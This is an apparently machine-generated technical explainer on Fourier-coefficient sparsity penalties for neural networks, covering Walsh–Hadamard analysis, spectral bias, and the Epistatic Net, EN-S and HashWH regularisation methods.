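# Sparsity penalties on Fourier coefficients and the interpretability of learned functions

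## What does it mean for a learned function to be sparse in a Fourier basis?

A trained neural network computes a function that maps an input, such as a string of bits or a whole number, to an output. If the set of possible inputs is finite, one can write the function as a weighted sum of simple standard functions, which are parities for bits and sines and cosines for numbers modulo p. The weights are the function's Fourier coefficients, and the list of them is its spectrum. A function is sparse in the Fourier basis when nearly all of its coefficients are zero or close to zero, so a few terms of the sum reproduce it.

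Researchers add a Fourier penalty to a network's training loss to favour sparse functions. The penalty is usually the sum of the absolute values of the function's Fourier coefficients, multiplied by a number λ that sets its strength. Researchers hope that a sparse function will predict better on inputs outside the training data and be easier for a person to understand. Both hopes assume that a sparse function is a simple one, but Fourier analysis has several measures of simplicity, and they give conflicting results even for ordinary functions.

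### Functions of bits as sums of parities

Write each bit as +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1. A parity is the product of a chosen subset S of the bits, written χ_S(x). It equals +1 when an even number of the chosen bits are −1, and −1 otherwise; the empty subset gives the constant 1. With n bits there are 2ⁿ subsets and so 2ⁿ parities. The textbook of O'Donnell (2021) proves that every real-valued function f of n bits is a weighted sum of parities in exactly one way:

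f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_S(x)

The number f̂(S) is the Fourier coefficient of f on S, and the Walsh–Hadamard transform computes these coefficients from the values of f. The degree of a term is the number of bits in S. A degree-one term describes the effect of a single bit, while a term of degree two or more describes an interaction, which is the joint effect of the bits in S.

To find a coefficient, multiply f by the parity and average over all 2ⁿ inputs:

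f̂(S) = average of f(x) χ_S(x)

Averaging f(x) χ_S(x) over all inputs gives the coefficient of f on S, because the product of two different parities averages to zero. In that product, every shared bit is squared and equals 1, which leaves the parity of the bits that belong to only one of the two sets. This parity is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, so every term of the sum except the one for S averages to zero. If f takes only the values ±1, the coefficient is the fraction of inputs on which f agrees with χ_S minus the fraction on which it disagrees.

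The same cancellation gives Parseval's identity:

average of f(x)² = Σ_S f̂(S)²

The right-hand side is the function's energy, which is always 1 for a function with values ±1. Applying the identity to the difference between two functions shows that their mean squared error equals the sum of the squared differences between their coefficients. Deleting a term from a function's Fourier expansion therefore introduces a mean squared error equal to the square of that term's coefficient.

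Take the majority of three bits, which returns whichever of +1 and −1 occurs more often among x₁, x₂ and x₃. The majority equals x₁ on six of the eight inputs and differs from it on two, so the coefficient of x₁ is (6 − 2)/8 = ½. By symmetry x₂ and x₃ have the same coefficient. The product x₁x₂x₃ agrees with the majority on the two unanimous inputs and disagrees on the six split ones (two +1s and one −1 have majority +1 but product −1), which gives (2 − 6)/8 = −½. The constant and the three pairs have coefficient zero, because flipping all three bits reverses the majority and leaves those parities unchanged. The full expansion is

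Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ½x₁x₂x₃

Four of the eight possible terms appear. The spectral L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, is 4 × ½ = 2, and the energy is 4 × ¼ = 1. Three quarters of the energy is at degree one and one quarter at degree three. In the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, O'Donnell (2012) derives the same formula but gives one half for each degree. This must be a slip, since three coefficients of ½ have three times the energy of one.

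Deleting the three-way term gives a mean squared error of ¼, but the sign of what remains, ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃), is correct on all eight inputs. The interaction can therefore be dropped when only the predicted class is needed, but not when the function's exact values are.

Papers scale the transform in different ways, as de Wolf (2008) points out in *A Brief Introduction to Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Cube*, and their values of λ are not comparable until these differences are corrected for. Here, as above, a coefficient is an average over inputs. Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2023), in *A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer to Overcome the Low-degree Spectral Bias*, divide the sum over inputs by √2ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ, so their coefficients are √2ⁿ times larger, or 32 times larger for ten bits. Aghazadeh, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Regularization Allows Data-frugal Learning over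 Combinatorial Spaces*, build a correction for this factor into the penalty strength, aiming to make the penalty on a linear function equal λ times the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

### Numbers modulo p

On the numbers 0 to p − 1, with arithmetic that wraps around at p, the natural basis functions are waves that complete a whole number of turns as x goes once round the cycle. The discrete Fourier transform writes

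f(x) = Σ_k f̂(k) e^(2πikx/p), where f̂(k) = average of f(x) e^(−2πikx/p)

and k runs from 0 to p − 1. Parseval's identity holds as before, with |f̂(k)|² in place of the square. When f is real, the terms for k and p − k combine into a cosine and a sine of the same frequency.

With p = 5, the function cos(2πx/5) takes the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. No value is zero, but the function has a single frequency. The function that is 1 at x = 0 and 0 elsewhere looks much simpler as a list of values, and its expansion uses every frequency available:

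1/5 + (2/5) cos(2πx/5) + (2/5) cos(4πx/5)

In the modular case, the L1 norm depends on whether the basis uses sines and cosines or complex exponentials. Shifting cos(2πx/5) by one place gives 0.31 cos(2πx/5) + 0.95 sin(2πx/5), which raises the sum of absolute weights on sines and cosines from 1 to 1.26 but leaves the sizes of the complex coefficients unchanged. The modular case also has no equivalent of degree. For prime p, multiplying every input by a fixed non-zero number modulo p only reorders the inputs, and the right multiplier can turn any non-zero frequency into any other, so frequency 1 is no simpler than frequency 2.

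### Few terms, small norm, low degree

For functions of bits, "simple" can refer to at least three properties of the Fourier spectrum. Fourier sparsity, in the strict sense, is the number of non-zero coefficients. The spectral L1 norm is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The degree is the largest number of bits in any term with a non-zero coefficient.

| Function | Terms | L1 norm | Degree |
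|---|---|---|---|
| A single bit, x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity of ten bits | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| (x₁ + … + x₁₀)/√10 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Majority of three bits | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Majority of five bits | 16 | 3.5 | 5 |
| AND of ten bits (1 if all are +1, otherwise 0) | 1,024 | 1 | 10 |
| Random ±1 function of ten bits | about 1,000 | about 26 | 10 |

Counting terms and taking the L1 norm give opposite results for the AND of ten bits. The function is the product of ten factors (1 + xᵢ)/2, which multiplies out to 1,024 terms with coefficient 1/1,024 each. That is the most terms a function of ten bits can have, but the L1 norm of its coefficients is only 1, the same as for a single bit.

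A function of energy 1 with k terms has an L1 norm of at most √k, so having few terms forces the norm to be small. For ten bits the ceiling is √1,024 = 32, and a random function comes close to it. The converse holds only approximately, and O'Donnell sets it as an exercise. Let L be the L1 norm. At most L²/ε coefficients can have size ε/L or more, since otherwise their absolute values would add up to more than L. The remaining coefficients are each smaller than ε/L, so the sum of their squares is at most (ε/L) × L = ε. A small norm thus guarantees that a short list of terms captures all but ε of the energy. With L = 2 and ε = 0.1, the list has at most 40 terms. This is a strong restriction for twenty bits, which have over a million parities, but no restriction for three bits, which have only eight. The guarantee is also trivial for the AND of ten bits, because the function's total energy is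 only 1/1,024, so even an empty list would leave out less than ε.

Functions computed by shallow decision trees are simple by all three measures. A decision tree reads one bit at a time and branches on its value. If it reads at most k bits on any path and its outputs lie between −1 and 1, its function has degree at most k, at most 4ᵏ terms and an L1 norm of at most 2ᵏ. Trees of depth three or four are among the most readable models, which gives some support to the idea that a simple spectrum and a readable function go together. But a function with a simple spectrum need not have a shallow tree. The parity of ten bits has the simplest spectrum in the table apart from a single bit, yet any tree that computes it must read all ten bits on every path.

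### Why the penalty uses absolute values

The most direct penalty would be the number of non-zero coefficients. But networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The count has no such direction, because it stays the same as a coefficient shrinks from 0.5 to 0.001 and drops only when the coefficient reaches exactly zero.

An L1 penalty, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, favors a concentrated spectrum over a spread-out one with the same energy (sum of squares). One coefficient of 1 and a hundred coefficients of 0.1 both have energy 1, but their L1 norms are 1 and 10. Penalizing the energy itself would be smooth but would not favor either spectrum. By Parseval's identity, the energy equals the average of f(x)², so this penalty would just shrink the network's outputs. The slope of the absolute value also stays the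 same however small the coefficient gets, so the push toward zero does not fade as it would with a square.

Gorji and colleagues describe the L1 norm as the tightest convex relaxation of the number of non-zero coefficients, meaning that it follows that number more closely than any other convex function. Convexity helps because a convex function has no local minima that aren't global, so a descent method can't get stuck in one. But the L1 norm is convex in the coefficients, which depend on a network's parameters in a complicated way. Aghazadeh and colleagues note that the penalty is generally not convex in those parameters. It reduces to the lasso, the standard method for linear regression with few non-zero weights, only when the learned function is linear. The lasso has well-understood guarantees.

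### What a preference for sparse functions is for

Suppose a task has ten input bits and labels for 200 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The labels don't determine the other 824 outputs, so 2⁸²⁴ ±1-valued functions fit the labels perfectly. An inductive bias is whatever leads a learning method to one of these functions rather than another. It can come from the network's architecture, its random initial parameters or the training procedure, and a Fourier penalty adds one deliberately.

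This bias discourages isolated exceptions. A function that is 1 on a single input and 0 on all others has 2ⁿ coefficients, each of size 1/2ⁿ, so its L1 norm is 1. A parity has the same norm, even though it fixes the output on every input. O'Donnell gives the general rule, a form of the uncertainty principle: the fraction of inputs on which a function is non-zero, multiplied by its number of non-zero coefficients, is at least 1. If a network follows a sparse rule and also memorises one exception, the exception slightly changes every coefficient, and the penalty rises by about as much as it would for a whole new parity of the same size. This is reasonable if the true function is a sum of a few parities, but it works against learning a rule with many isolated exceptions.

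Whether real functions are sums of a few parities is an empirical matter. Aghazadeh and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers measured a protein's function for every combination of a set of mutations, then computed the spectrum. The spectra were often approximately sparse, and the largest coefficients corresponded to physically meaningful interactions.

Findings like these are the main reason to think a short list of terms could explain a learned function. Each term corresponds to a specific set of input variables, and its coefficient gives the direction and size of their joint effect. Because the terms add up, a reader can consider them one at a time, and Parseval's identity gives the exact error from ignoring any of them. Twenty such terms give a complete account of what the function does on a million inputs, which no list of a network's parameters provides.

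How well a short list of terms explains a function depends on the basis. If the bits are written as 0 and 1 and the basis functions are ordinary products of them, the AND of ten bits is a single term, while the parity of ten bits needs 1,023. Even the majority of three bits is better described as "the value that at least two of the three share" than by its Fourier expansion. *Fourier sparsity, spectral norm, and the Log-rank conjecture* asks a mathematical version of the question: a sparse spectrum should make a function simple, "but in which aspects?" Mathematics alone cannot settle whether people find an expansion with few terms easy to understand.

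### The preference networks already have

Ordinary networks have their own inductive bias, which *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026) defines, for functions of bits, as "a preference for lower-degree terms in the Fourier-Walsh expansion". In *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, Yang and Salman (2019) worked out where this bias comes from in fully connected networks in the limit of infinite width, which makes the mathematics tractable.

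In that limit, gradient descent on the squared error over all inputs acts on each parity separately. Each step multiplies the error in a parity's coefficient by 1 − 2αμ, where α is the step size and μ depends on the architecture and the parity's degree, but not on which bits the parity contains. Parities with larger μ are learned faster. Yang and Salman proved that μ never increases from one even degree to the next higher one, or from one odd degree to the next higher one. The typical sizes of the coefficients in a randomly initialized network follow the same ordering.

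The theorem allows the values to be equal, so the bias can be strong or absent. In networks with two hidden layers and seven input bits, the strength of the bias depended on the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to its input. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the constant term accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variance of a random network. With the S-shaped function erf, the bias was weaker. In a 32-layer erf network with large weights, all odd degrees had the same μ, so a random network of that kind was not biased towards the lower odd degrees.

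Networks with real-valued inputs behave similarly, fitting low frequencies before high ones. The activation function matters there too, but *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) reports the opposite ranking, in which the kinks of ReLU weaken the bias and smooth functions such as tanh strengthen it. A claim about the simplicity bias of networks on one kind of input may therefore not hold for another.

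Researchers usually measure the simplicity of transformers by sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the output at a given input. The formulas in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) imply that for a ±1-valued function, the average sensitivity over all inputs equals Σ_S |S| f̂(S)², the Fourier energy weighted by degree. For the majority of three, this is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5. Counting directly gives the same average, since no flip changes the output on the two unanimous inputs and two flips change it on each of the other six. Haris and colleagues assume that "simpler functions are inherently more interpretable", but by simplicity they mean energy at low degree, which is not directly related to the number of terms.

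A function that is sparse in the Fourier basis can still be hard to learn. Transformers fail in practice to learn the parity of all N input bits, which is a single Fourier term of degree N, although parameter settings that compute it exist. In the experiments in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026), transformers reliably learned the majority function, which for odd N has 2^(N−1) terms, one for each odd-sized subset of the bits.

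Low degree alone doesn't explain which functions transformers compute either. Kövér and colleagues proved that a randomly initialised transformer almost surely computes a function with many inputs at which hardly any bit flip changes the output. For long enough inputs, this rules out parity and also the function that returns the first bit, even though the latter has only one term, of degree one.

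The difference also affects how a function can be learned. If a function has nearly all its energy at degrees up to k, a learner can estimate all the roughly nᵏ low-degree coefficients from randomly chosen examples. A small L1 norm guarantees that a short list of important terms exists but doesn't identify which of the 2ⁿ parities are on it. The efficient method that O'Donnell presents for learning such functions requires the function's values at inputs the learner chooses, which training a network on a fixed dataset doesn't allow.

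An L1 penalty on the spectrum treats all degrees alike. A coefficient of ½ adds ½ to the norm whether it belongs to x₁ or to the product of ten bits. Adding the penalty to an ordinary network therefore introduces a bias toward sparsity that is distinct from the network's existing bias toward low degree. The two can conflict when the function to be learned has a few large terms of high degree. Gorji and colleagues argue that on real data, keeping the large coefficients of any degree matters more than keeping the degree low.

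## How is a Fourier penalty added to training and computed?

A network normally learns by minimising a task loss, such as the average squared error on the labelled examples. A Fourier penalty adds a second term:

loss(θ) = task loss(θ) + λ Σ_S |f̂_θ(S)|

Here θ is the network's parameters and f_θ is the function it computes. The task loss covers only the labelled inputs, while the penalty covers all 2ⁿ inputs because each Fourier coefficient is an average over all of them. The penalty needs no labels because that average uses the network's own outputs. With 100 labelled examples of a 13-bit function, the penalty also constrains the network's outputs on the 8,092 unlabelled inputs.

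In *Epistatic Net allows the sparse spectral regularization of deep neural networks* (2021), Aghazadeh, Nisonoff and colleagues trained networks on this loss to predict the effects of mutations in proteins and bacteria. Their formula sums the squared errors instead of averaging them and scales the coefficients by √2ⁿ. If their formula is taken as written, their penalty strength of 0.1 corresponds to λ ≈ 0.09 in the formula above with 13 bits and 100 examples, and to λ ≈ 0.45 with 13 bits and 20 examples.

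### The gradient of the penalty

Gradient descent needs to know how the penalty changes when one output f(x) changes. The slope of an absolute value is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one, and raising f(x) by a small amount raises f̂(S) by χ_S(x)/2ⁿ times that amount. Therefore

∂/∂f(x) Σ_S |f̂(S)| = (1/2ⁿ) Σ_S sign(f̂(S)) χ_S(x)

The sum on the right is a Fourier expansion with each coefficient replaced by its sign. Computing the gradient therefore takes two transforms, one to get the coefficients from the outputs and one to turn their signs back into a value for every input. The absolute value has a kink at zero, where any slope between −1 and 1 is valid, and software usually uses 0.

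Suppose a network has learned the majority of three bits, whose four coefficients all have size ½, plus a spurious term, 0.1x₁x₂. If the eight outputs could change independently, gradient descent on the penalty would shrink all five coefficients at the same rate. When the spurious term reached zero, the others would have size 0.4, leaving the majority function multiplied by 0.8.

Each parameter in a real network affects many outputs, so the outputs cannot change independently. The penalty's gradient with respect to a parameter is the average, over all inputs x, of Σ_S sign(f̂(S)) χ_S(x) times the derivative of f(x) with respect to that parameter. A step that lowers the total penalty can therefore make an individual coefficient larger. Training is not guaranteed to reach the lowest possible loss, but Aghazadeh and colleagues report that it converged smoothly to useful solutions, in most experiments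 from a single random initialisation.

### Why a penalty on the weights is different

The penalty reduces to the lasso for a linear model because f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ is already a Fourier expansion. Its coefficients are the weights, so the penalty is λ Σ|θᵢ|.

One could extend the lasso to interactions by giving the model a separate weight for each of the 2ⁿ parities. This approach has a strong guarantee that the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of true terms and only with the logarithm of 2ⁿ. Aghazadeh and colleagues consider it in their 2022 paper on spectral regularisation but prefer a network with a penalty, because real functions often have additional structure that networks tend to pick up and nobody can write down in advance.

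A deep network with few non-zero weights can still have many non-zero Fourier coefficients, because its weights are not the coefficients themselves. For example, a single ReLU unit can compute the AND of ten bits as max(0, x₁ + … + x₁₀ − 9) with ten weights and one bias, but this function has 1,024 non-zero coefficients. Penalties on weights and on Fourier coefficients also respond differently to rescaling. Doubling the weights and bias that feed a ReLU unit and halving its outgoing weights generally changes the sum of absolute weights, but leaves the function and its spectrum unchanged. Aghazadeh and colleagues tried L1 and L2 penalties on the weights of various layers, but the resulting networks were still less accurate than the one with the Fourier penalty.

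Some architectures use Fourier coefficients directly as parameters. *WARP Logic Neural Networks* (2026) builds a network from small Boolean units and stores each unit as its Walsh–Hadamard coefficients. A unit with two inputs has four coefficients. For example, (0, 0, 0, 1) gives XOR, and (−½, ½, ½, ½) gives AND. A spectral penalty on a unit is then an ordinary penalty on its parameters. The paper's penalty squares the coefficients, so it does not favour sparsity, and it applies to each unit's spectrum rather than the whole network's.

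### Three places to attach the penalty

The penalty described so far applies to the input–output function. It is the most direct way to make the whole function sparse, but it also requires the most computation because it depends on the network's output for every possible input.

Penalizing the embedding matrix, which stores one vector for each input symbol, takes less computation. In a network that does arithmetic modulo p, this matrix has p rows, and each column is a function on the numbers 0 to p − 1. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) computes the Fourier coefficients of such a matrix by multiplying it by the p × p Fourier matrix. *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models* (Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani, 2026) uses the same calculation during training, adding an L1 penalty on the Fourier coefficients of the embedding and unembedding matrices.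 The unembedding matrix converts the last internal vector into scores for the possible answers.

For p = 113 and vectors of 128 coordinates, direct multiplication takes about 1.6 million operations and doesn't require an extra run of the network. Because the coefficients are linear in the matrix entries, the penalty is also convex in those entries, unlike a penalty on the input–output function. But it doesn't constrain the layers in between. Training can lower the penalty on the embedding without changing what the network computes, by shrinking the embedding and enlarging the next layer's weights by the same factor, unless something else in the loss keeps those weights small.

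The third target is the network's attributions. In 2020 Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje, in *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models*, trained networks to predict from a stretch of DNA whether proteins bind to it. For each training sequence they compute an attribution score for every position from the gradient of the output with respect to the input. They smooth the scores slightly, take the discrete Fourier transform along the sequence, and divide the sizes of the positive-frequency components by their sum. If mᵢ is the resulting share of frequency i, the penalty is

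1 − Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ

The weight wᵢ is 1 up to a cutoff frequency and falls gradually above it. The cutoff is based on the length of the shortest DNA pattern a protein is likely to recognise, about six or seven letters.

This penalty favours low frequencies rather than a small number of frequencies. The shares mᵢ add up to 1, so their L1 norm is constant and penalising it would have no effect. Attributions that alternate in sign from one letter to the next are as sparse as possible, with a single frequency, but they receive a large penalty because that frequency is the highest. The transform runs over the positions within one sequence, so an input of 1,000 letters has about 500 positive frequencies. A transform of the input–output function would run over all possible sequences and have 4¹⁰⁰⁰ coefficients. The main extra computation is a second round of differentiation, since the penalty depends on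 a gradient and training needs the gradient of the penalty.

### Computing the exact penalty

Epistatic Net, the method of the 2021 paper, computes the exact spectrum at every training step by evaluating the network on all 2ⁿ inputs and applying the fast Walsh–Hadamard transform. The transform makes n passes over the outputs, one for each bit. Each pass pairs the entries whose positions differ only in that bit and replaces each pair with its sum and difference. Dividing the final entries by 2ⁿ gives the coefficients. The transform takes n2ⁿ additions and subtractions, compared with about 4ⁿ for computing each coefficient separately.

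For 13 bits, this means 8,192 evaluations and about 106,000 additions per step, which takes little compute. The number of evaluations rises to about a million for 20 bits and 34 million for 25. Each evaluation runs the whole network, and training must also store the intermediate results to compute the gradient. Gorji and colleagues put the practical limit at about 20 bits, and Aghazadeh and colleagues at about 25. One protein in the 2021 paper has 236 sites that may or may not be mutated, which gives about 10⁷¹ possible inputs.

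### EN-S: pulling the network toward a sparse function

For longer inputs, Aghazadeh and colleagues developed a scalable version called EN-S. Alongside the network it maintains a separate function s(x) with only k Fourier terms, and it compares the two on a fixed sample of inputs. Training repeats three steps:

1. Hold s fixed and train the network by gradient descent on the task loss plus (ρ/2) Σ (f_θ(x) − s(x) + γ(x))², where the sum runs over the sampled inputs and ρ is a constant.
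2. Hold the network fixed and search for the k-term function s that best matches f_θ(x) + γ(x) on the sample.
3. Add the remaining gap, f_θ(x) − s(x), to γ(x).

The number γ(x) is a running total of the gaps at input x. If the network's output stays above s(x) round after round, γ(x) grows, and step 1 pulls the output down harder.

This scheme is a form of the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a standard way to split an optimisation problem into two easier ones. Starting from the exact penalty, the derivation introduces a second copy u of the spectrum, applies the L1 penalty to u, and requires u to equal the network's spectrum. By Parseval's identity, the two can be compared through outputs instead of coefficients. EN-S approximates this comparison by using outputs only on the sample. ADMM's usual guarantees are for convex problems, and neural network training is non-convex.

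In the exact scheme, step 2 would shrink every coefficient by λ/ρ and set any coefficient smaller than that to zero. (The paper inverts this threshold, giving it as ρ/2λ in the present notation.) EN-S instead searches for the best function with a chosen number of terms, and this search produces the sparsity. The network therefore receives a squared penalty for its distance from a sparse function, and never an L1 penalty.

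### How the peeling decoder finds the large coefficients

Step 2 has to find a few large coefficients among 2ⁿ without evaluating the network on all 2ⁿ inputs. EN-S uses the algorithm from *SPRIGHT* (Li, Bradley and colleagues, 2015), which needs the function's values at specific inputs that it selects. A network can provide these values because it can be run on any input, whereas a laboratory that can only measure random mutants cannot.

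We can label each parity of four bits with a string that has a 1 for every bit it contains, so 0110 stands for x₂x₃. If we evaluate a function of four bits only on the four inputs where x₁ = x₂ = +1, then 0110 and 1010 both reduce to x₃, and no calculation on these outputs can tell them apart. A small transform of the four outputs gives four sums, or buckets, each of which adds up the four coefficients whose labels share the last two digits. Sampling the inputs where x₃ = x₄ = +1 gives four more buckets, which group the coefficients by their first two digits.

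In an example from Li and colleagues, the only non-zero coefficients are 2 at 0100, 4 at 0110, 1 at 1010 and 1 at 1111. The buckets then contain:

| Grouped by | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last two digits | 2 | 0 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 |
| First two digits | 0 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 1 | 1 |

The 2 in the first row is alone in its bucket and is the coefficient of 0100. Subtracting it from the 6 in the second row leaves 4, which is now alone and is the coefficient of 0110. Subtracting that 4 from the 5 in the first row leaves 1, the coefficient of 1010. The last coefficient, that of 1111, is alone in both of its buckets. This repeated subtraction is called peeling.

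To recognise a bucket that holds a single coefficient, the algorithm samples again with an offset, which flips chosen bits in every sampled input. Flipping x₁ reverses the sign of every coefficient whose label has a 1 as its first bit. If a bucket holds only one coefficient, its sum stays the same size, and the flips that reverse its sign reveal the coefficient's label. The bucket that sums to 5 changes from 4 + 1 to 4 − 1 = 3, so it must hold more than one coefficient.

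Peeling stops early if every occupied bucket holds at least two coefficients. Four equal coefficients at 1010, 1001, 0110 and 0101 would cause this, since each shares a bucket with another in both groupings. Li and colleagues prove that the probability of such failures approaches zero as the problem grows, provided that the large coefficients lie at random positions and number far fewer than 2ⁿ. Neither the number of samples nor the running time then depends directly on 2ⁿ. For EN-S, Aghazadeh and colleagues quote figures for a version that needs on the order of kn² samples and kn³ operations. Li and colleagues also describe a version that needs on the order of kn samples and kn² operations.

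A trained network does not quite meet the conditions of the proof. Its large coefficients tend to have low degree, so they are not at random positions, and its many small coefficients act as noise that may not resemble the independent random noise in the theorem. Aghazadeh and colleagues tested the decoder on an ordinary network trained on the 236-site green fluorescent protein avGFP, using two separate samples of 5,074,944 inputs each. The two sets of degree-one coefficients agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). Only 10 per cent of the recovered second-order interactions were exactly the same, although the others correlated when averaged over small neighbourhoods of sites. All the interactions together accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variance in this network, so the unstable part was also small, but a single run is still not a reliable way to find out which pairs of sites interact.

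EN-S is also slow because it evaluates the network on the whole fixed sample at every gradient step and runs the decoder at the end of every epoch (one pass through the training data). Even after Gorji and colleagues moved the decoder's network evaluations to a graphics processor, the transform took more than half the time of each epoch.

### HashWH: penalising the buckets

Most of the decoder's computation identifies which coefficients are large. An L1 penalty requires only the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, so HashWH, the method of Gorji and colleagues, keeps only the decoder's first stage, which sorts the coefficients into buckets.

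Write the bits as 0 and 1 again, with 0 for +1. At each training step HashWH draws a random matrix σ of zeros and ones with n rows and b columns, where b is much smaller than n. For each of the 2ᵇ strings z of b bits, it evaluates the network at the input σz, with the arithmetic done modulo 2. For a parity with label s, the value at this input is (−1) raised to the power s·σz, and s·σz equals (σᵀs)·z. The network's outputs on the sample are therefore

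f(σz) = Σ_s f̂(s) (−1)^((σᵀs)·z)

All parities with the same value of σᵀs behave identically on the sampled inputs, so a transform of the 2ᵇ outputs returns the sum of their coefficients:

bucket(t) = sum of f̂(s) over all s with σᵀs = t

The penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the buckets. Its gradient comes from the same formula as before, applied to a function of b bits. Gorji and colleagues compute the transform as a matrix multiplication, which suits GPUs.

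The bucketed norm never exceeds the true one, because the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. It is smaller whenever coefficients of opposite sign land in the same bucket.

The majority function on three bits shows how bucketing can underestimate the norm. Its coefficients are ½ at 100, 010 and 001 and −½ at 111, so its true norm is 2. Let σ have the rows (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The labels 100 and 010 go to bucket 10, whose sum is ½ + ½ = 1. The labels 001 and 111 go to bucket 01, whose sum is ½ − ½ = 0. The other two buckets contain only zero coefficients, so the bucketed norm is 1, half the true value.

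The error arises because, with this σ, HashWH evaluates the network only on the four inputs where x₁ and x₂ are equal. On those inputs the majority equals x₁, which has norm 1.

A collision also distorts the gradient. The penalty pushes every coefficient in a bucket equally, in the direction that brings the bucket's total closer to zero. If a bucket holds 0.5 and −0.4, the total is 0.1, so the penalty lowers both coefficients, which moves 0.5 toward zero but −0.4 away from it.

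### Why a new hash at every step helps

If σ stayed the same throughout training, the penalty would depend on the same 2ᵇ inputs at every step. In the example, the coefficients of x₃ and x₁x₂x₃ could then be any size without being penalized, as long as they cancelled. Drawing a new σ changes both the sampled inputs and the groups of coefficients that share a bucket.

Putting the majority function's four coefficients into four buckets is an extremely crowded case. Of the 64 possible matrices with three rows and two columns, 24 keep the four terms in separate buckets and give the correct norm of 2, and the other 40 give 1. The gradient shrinks the three-way term for 24 of the matrices, has no effect on it for 36 and enlarges it for 4. Averaged over many steps, the gradient shrinks the term, but more weakly than under the exact penalty.

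Collisions become rare with more buckets, since any two labels land in the same bucket with probability 1/2ᵇ. If a function has k large coefficients, each collides with another in at most a fraction (k − 1)/2ᵇ of the steps, on average. (Gorji and colleagues give the expected number of collisions among all k as (k − 1)²/2ᵇ, but their sum runs over ordered pairs and should give k(k − 1)/2ᵇ.) For k = 25, this fraction is 19 per cent with b = 7, 2.3 per cent with b = 10 and 0.3 per cent with b = 13. Because the draws are independent, the total number of collisions over many steps is very unlikely to be far above the expected number. For 1,000 steps with b = 7, the probability of twice the expected number is below 10⁻²⁷, according to a bound that Gorji and colleagues derive.

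These figures cover only the large coefficients. Each bucket also collects many small ones, on average 2⁴⁰ for 50 bits and b = 10, which largely cancel. A function with values ±1 can have a true norm of up to √(2ⁿ), or about 34 million for n = 50 bits, but its bucketed norm cannot exceed √(2ᵇ), or 32 for b = 10. HashWH therefore penalises a dense spectrum far less than the exact norm would, and a value of λ that suits one b may not suit another.

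Setting b = n gives the exact penalty only if σ is invertible, so that every label gets its own bucket. Only 168 of the 512 possible 3 × 3 matrices of bits are invertible, and for large n the share is about 29 per cent. An exact calculation therefore needs a deliberately chosen σ, such as the identity matrix.

### What the three methods cost

The table compares the work each method adds to ordinary training. The EN-S estimates come from Gorji and colleagues, and 2ᵐ is the number of buckets in the decoder. Their sample count is lower than the kn² that Aghazadeh and colleagues quote.

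| Method | Extra network evaluations per step | Further work | What training penalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistatic Net | 2ⁿ, all inputs | n2ⁿ additions per step | The exact spectral L1 norm |
| EN-S | about 2ᵐn, the same inputs each time | about 2ᵐn³ operations per epoch | Squared distance from a function with k terms |
| HashWH | 2ᵇ, new inputs each time | b2ᵇ additions per step with a fast transform | The L1 norm of the bucket sums |

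Gorji and colleagues used values of b from 7 to 13 for most of their data, or 128 to 8,192 evaluations per step, whether the input has 40 bits or 80. For the 236-bit protein they also tried b = 16. They estimate that at b ≈ 18, HashWH would use as many evaluations on this protein as EN-S does with m = 7, but would still run at least twice as fast because it skips the decoder. On synthetic 50-bit functions, HashWH reached any given accuracy with orders of magnitude less training time than EN-S.

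### Inputs with more than two values

All three methods require binary inputs, but a site in a protein can hold any of 20 amino acids. The usual workaround is one-hot encoding, which represents each site with 20 bits, exactly one of which is 1. GB1, a protein-binding domain with four varied sites, then becomes a function of 80 bits. Only 160,000 of the 2⁸⁰ strings, or about one in 10¹⁹, describe real variants. An average over all strings is therefore almost entirely over inputs that cannot occur, and a function whose spectrum is sparse on those inputs may not have a sparse spectrum on real proteins. For GB1, EN-S evaluated the network on 215,040 strings. The 2021 paper calls these strings proteins, but only 160,000 variants exist.

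A better-suited transform replaces the signs ±1 with q-th roots of unity, where q is the number of values per position. It combines the two transforms of the previous section. Each position has its own cycle of waves, and a basis function is a product of waves from several positions. GB1 then has 20⁴ = 160,000 coefficients, so computing the penalty exactly would take fewer evaluations per step than EN-S used.

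*Efficiently Computing Sparse Fourier Transforms of q-ary Functions* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2023) introduces q-SFT, a sparse transform for longer sequences. For a function on sequences of length n over an alphabet of q letters, it finds S non-zero coefficients using on the order of Sn evaluations of the function and Sn² log q operations. As with SPRIGHT, the guarantee holds when S is much smaller than the number of possible sequences.

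q-SFT assumes that every position has the same number of values. A function whose three positions have 2, 3 and 20 values has 120 inputs, but padding every position to 20 values raises that to 8,000. GFast, which Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025), in *Efficient Algorithm for Sparse Fourier Transform of Generalized q-ary Functions*, introduced, handles unequal positions directly. On synthetic functions it ran 8 times faster than earlier algorithms and needed 16 times fewer samples. On models that diagnose heart disease or predict protein function, it needed up to 13 times fewer.

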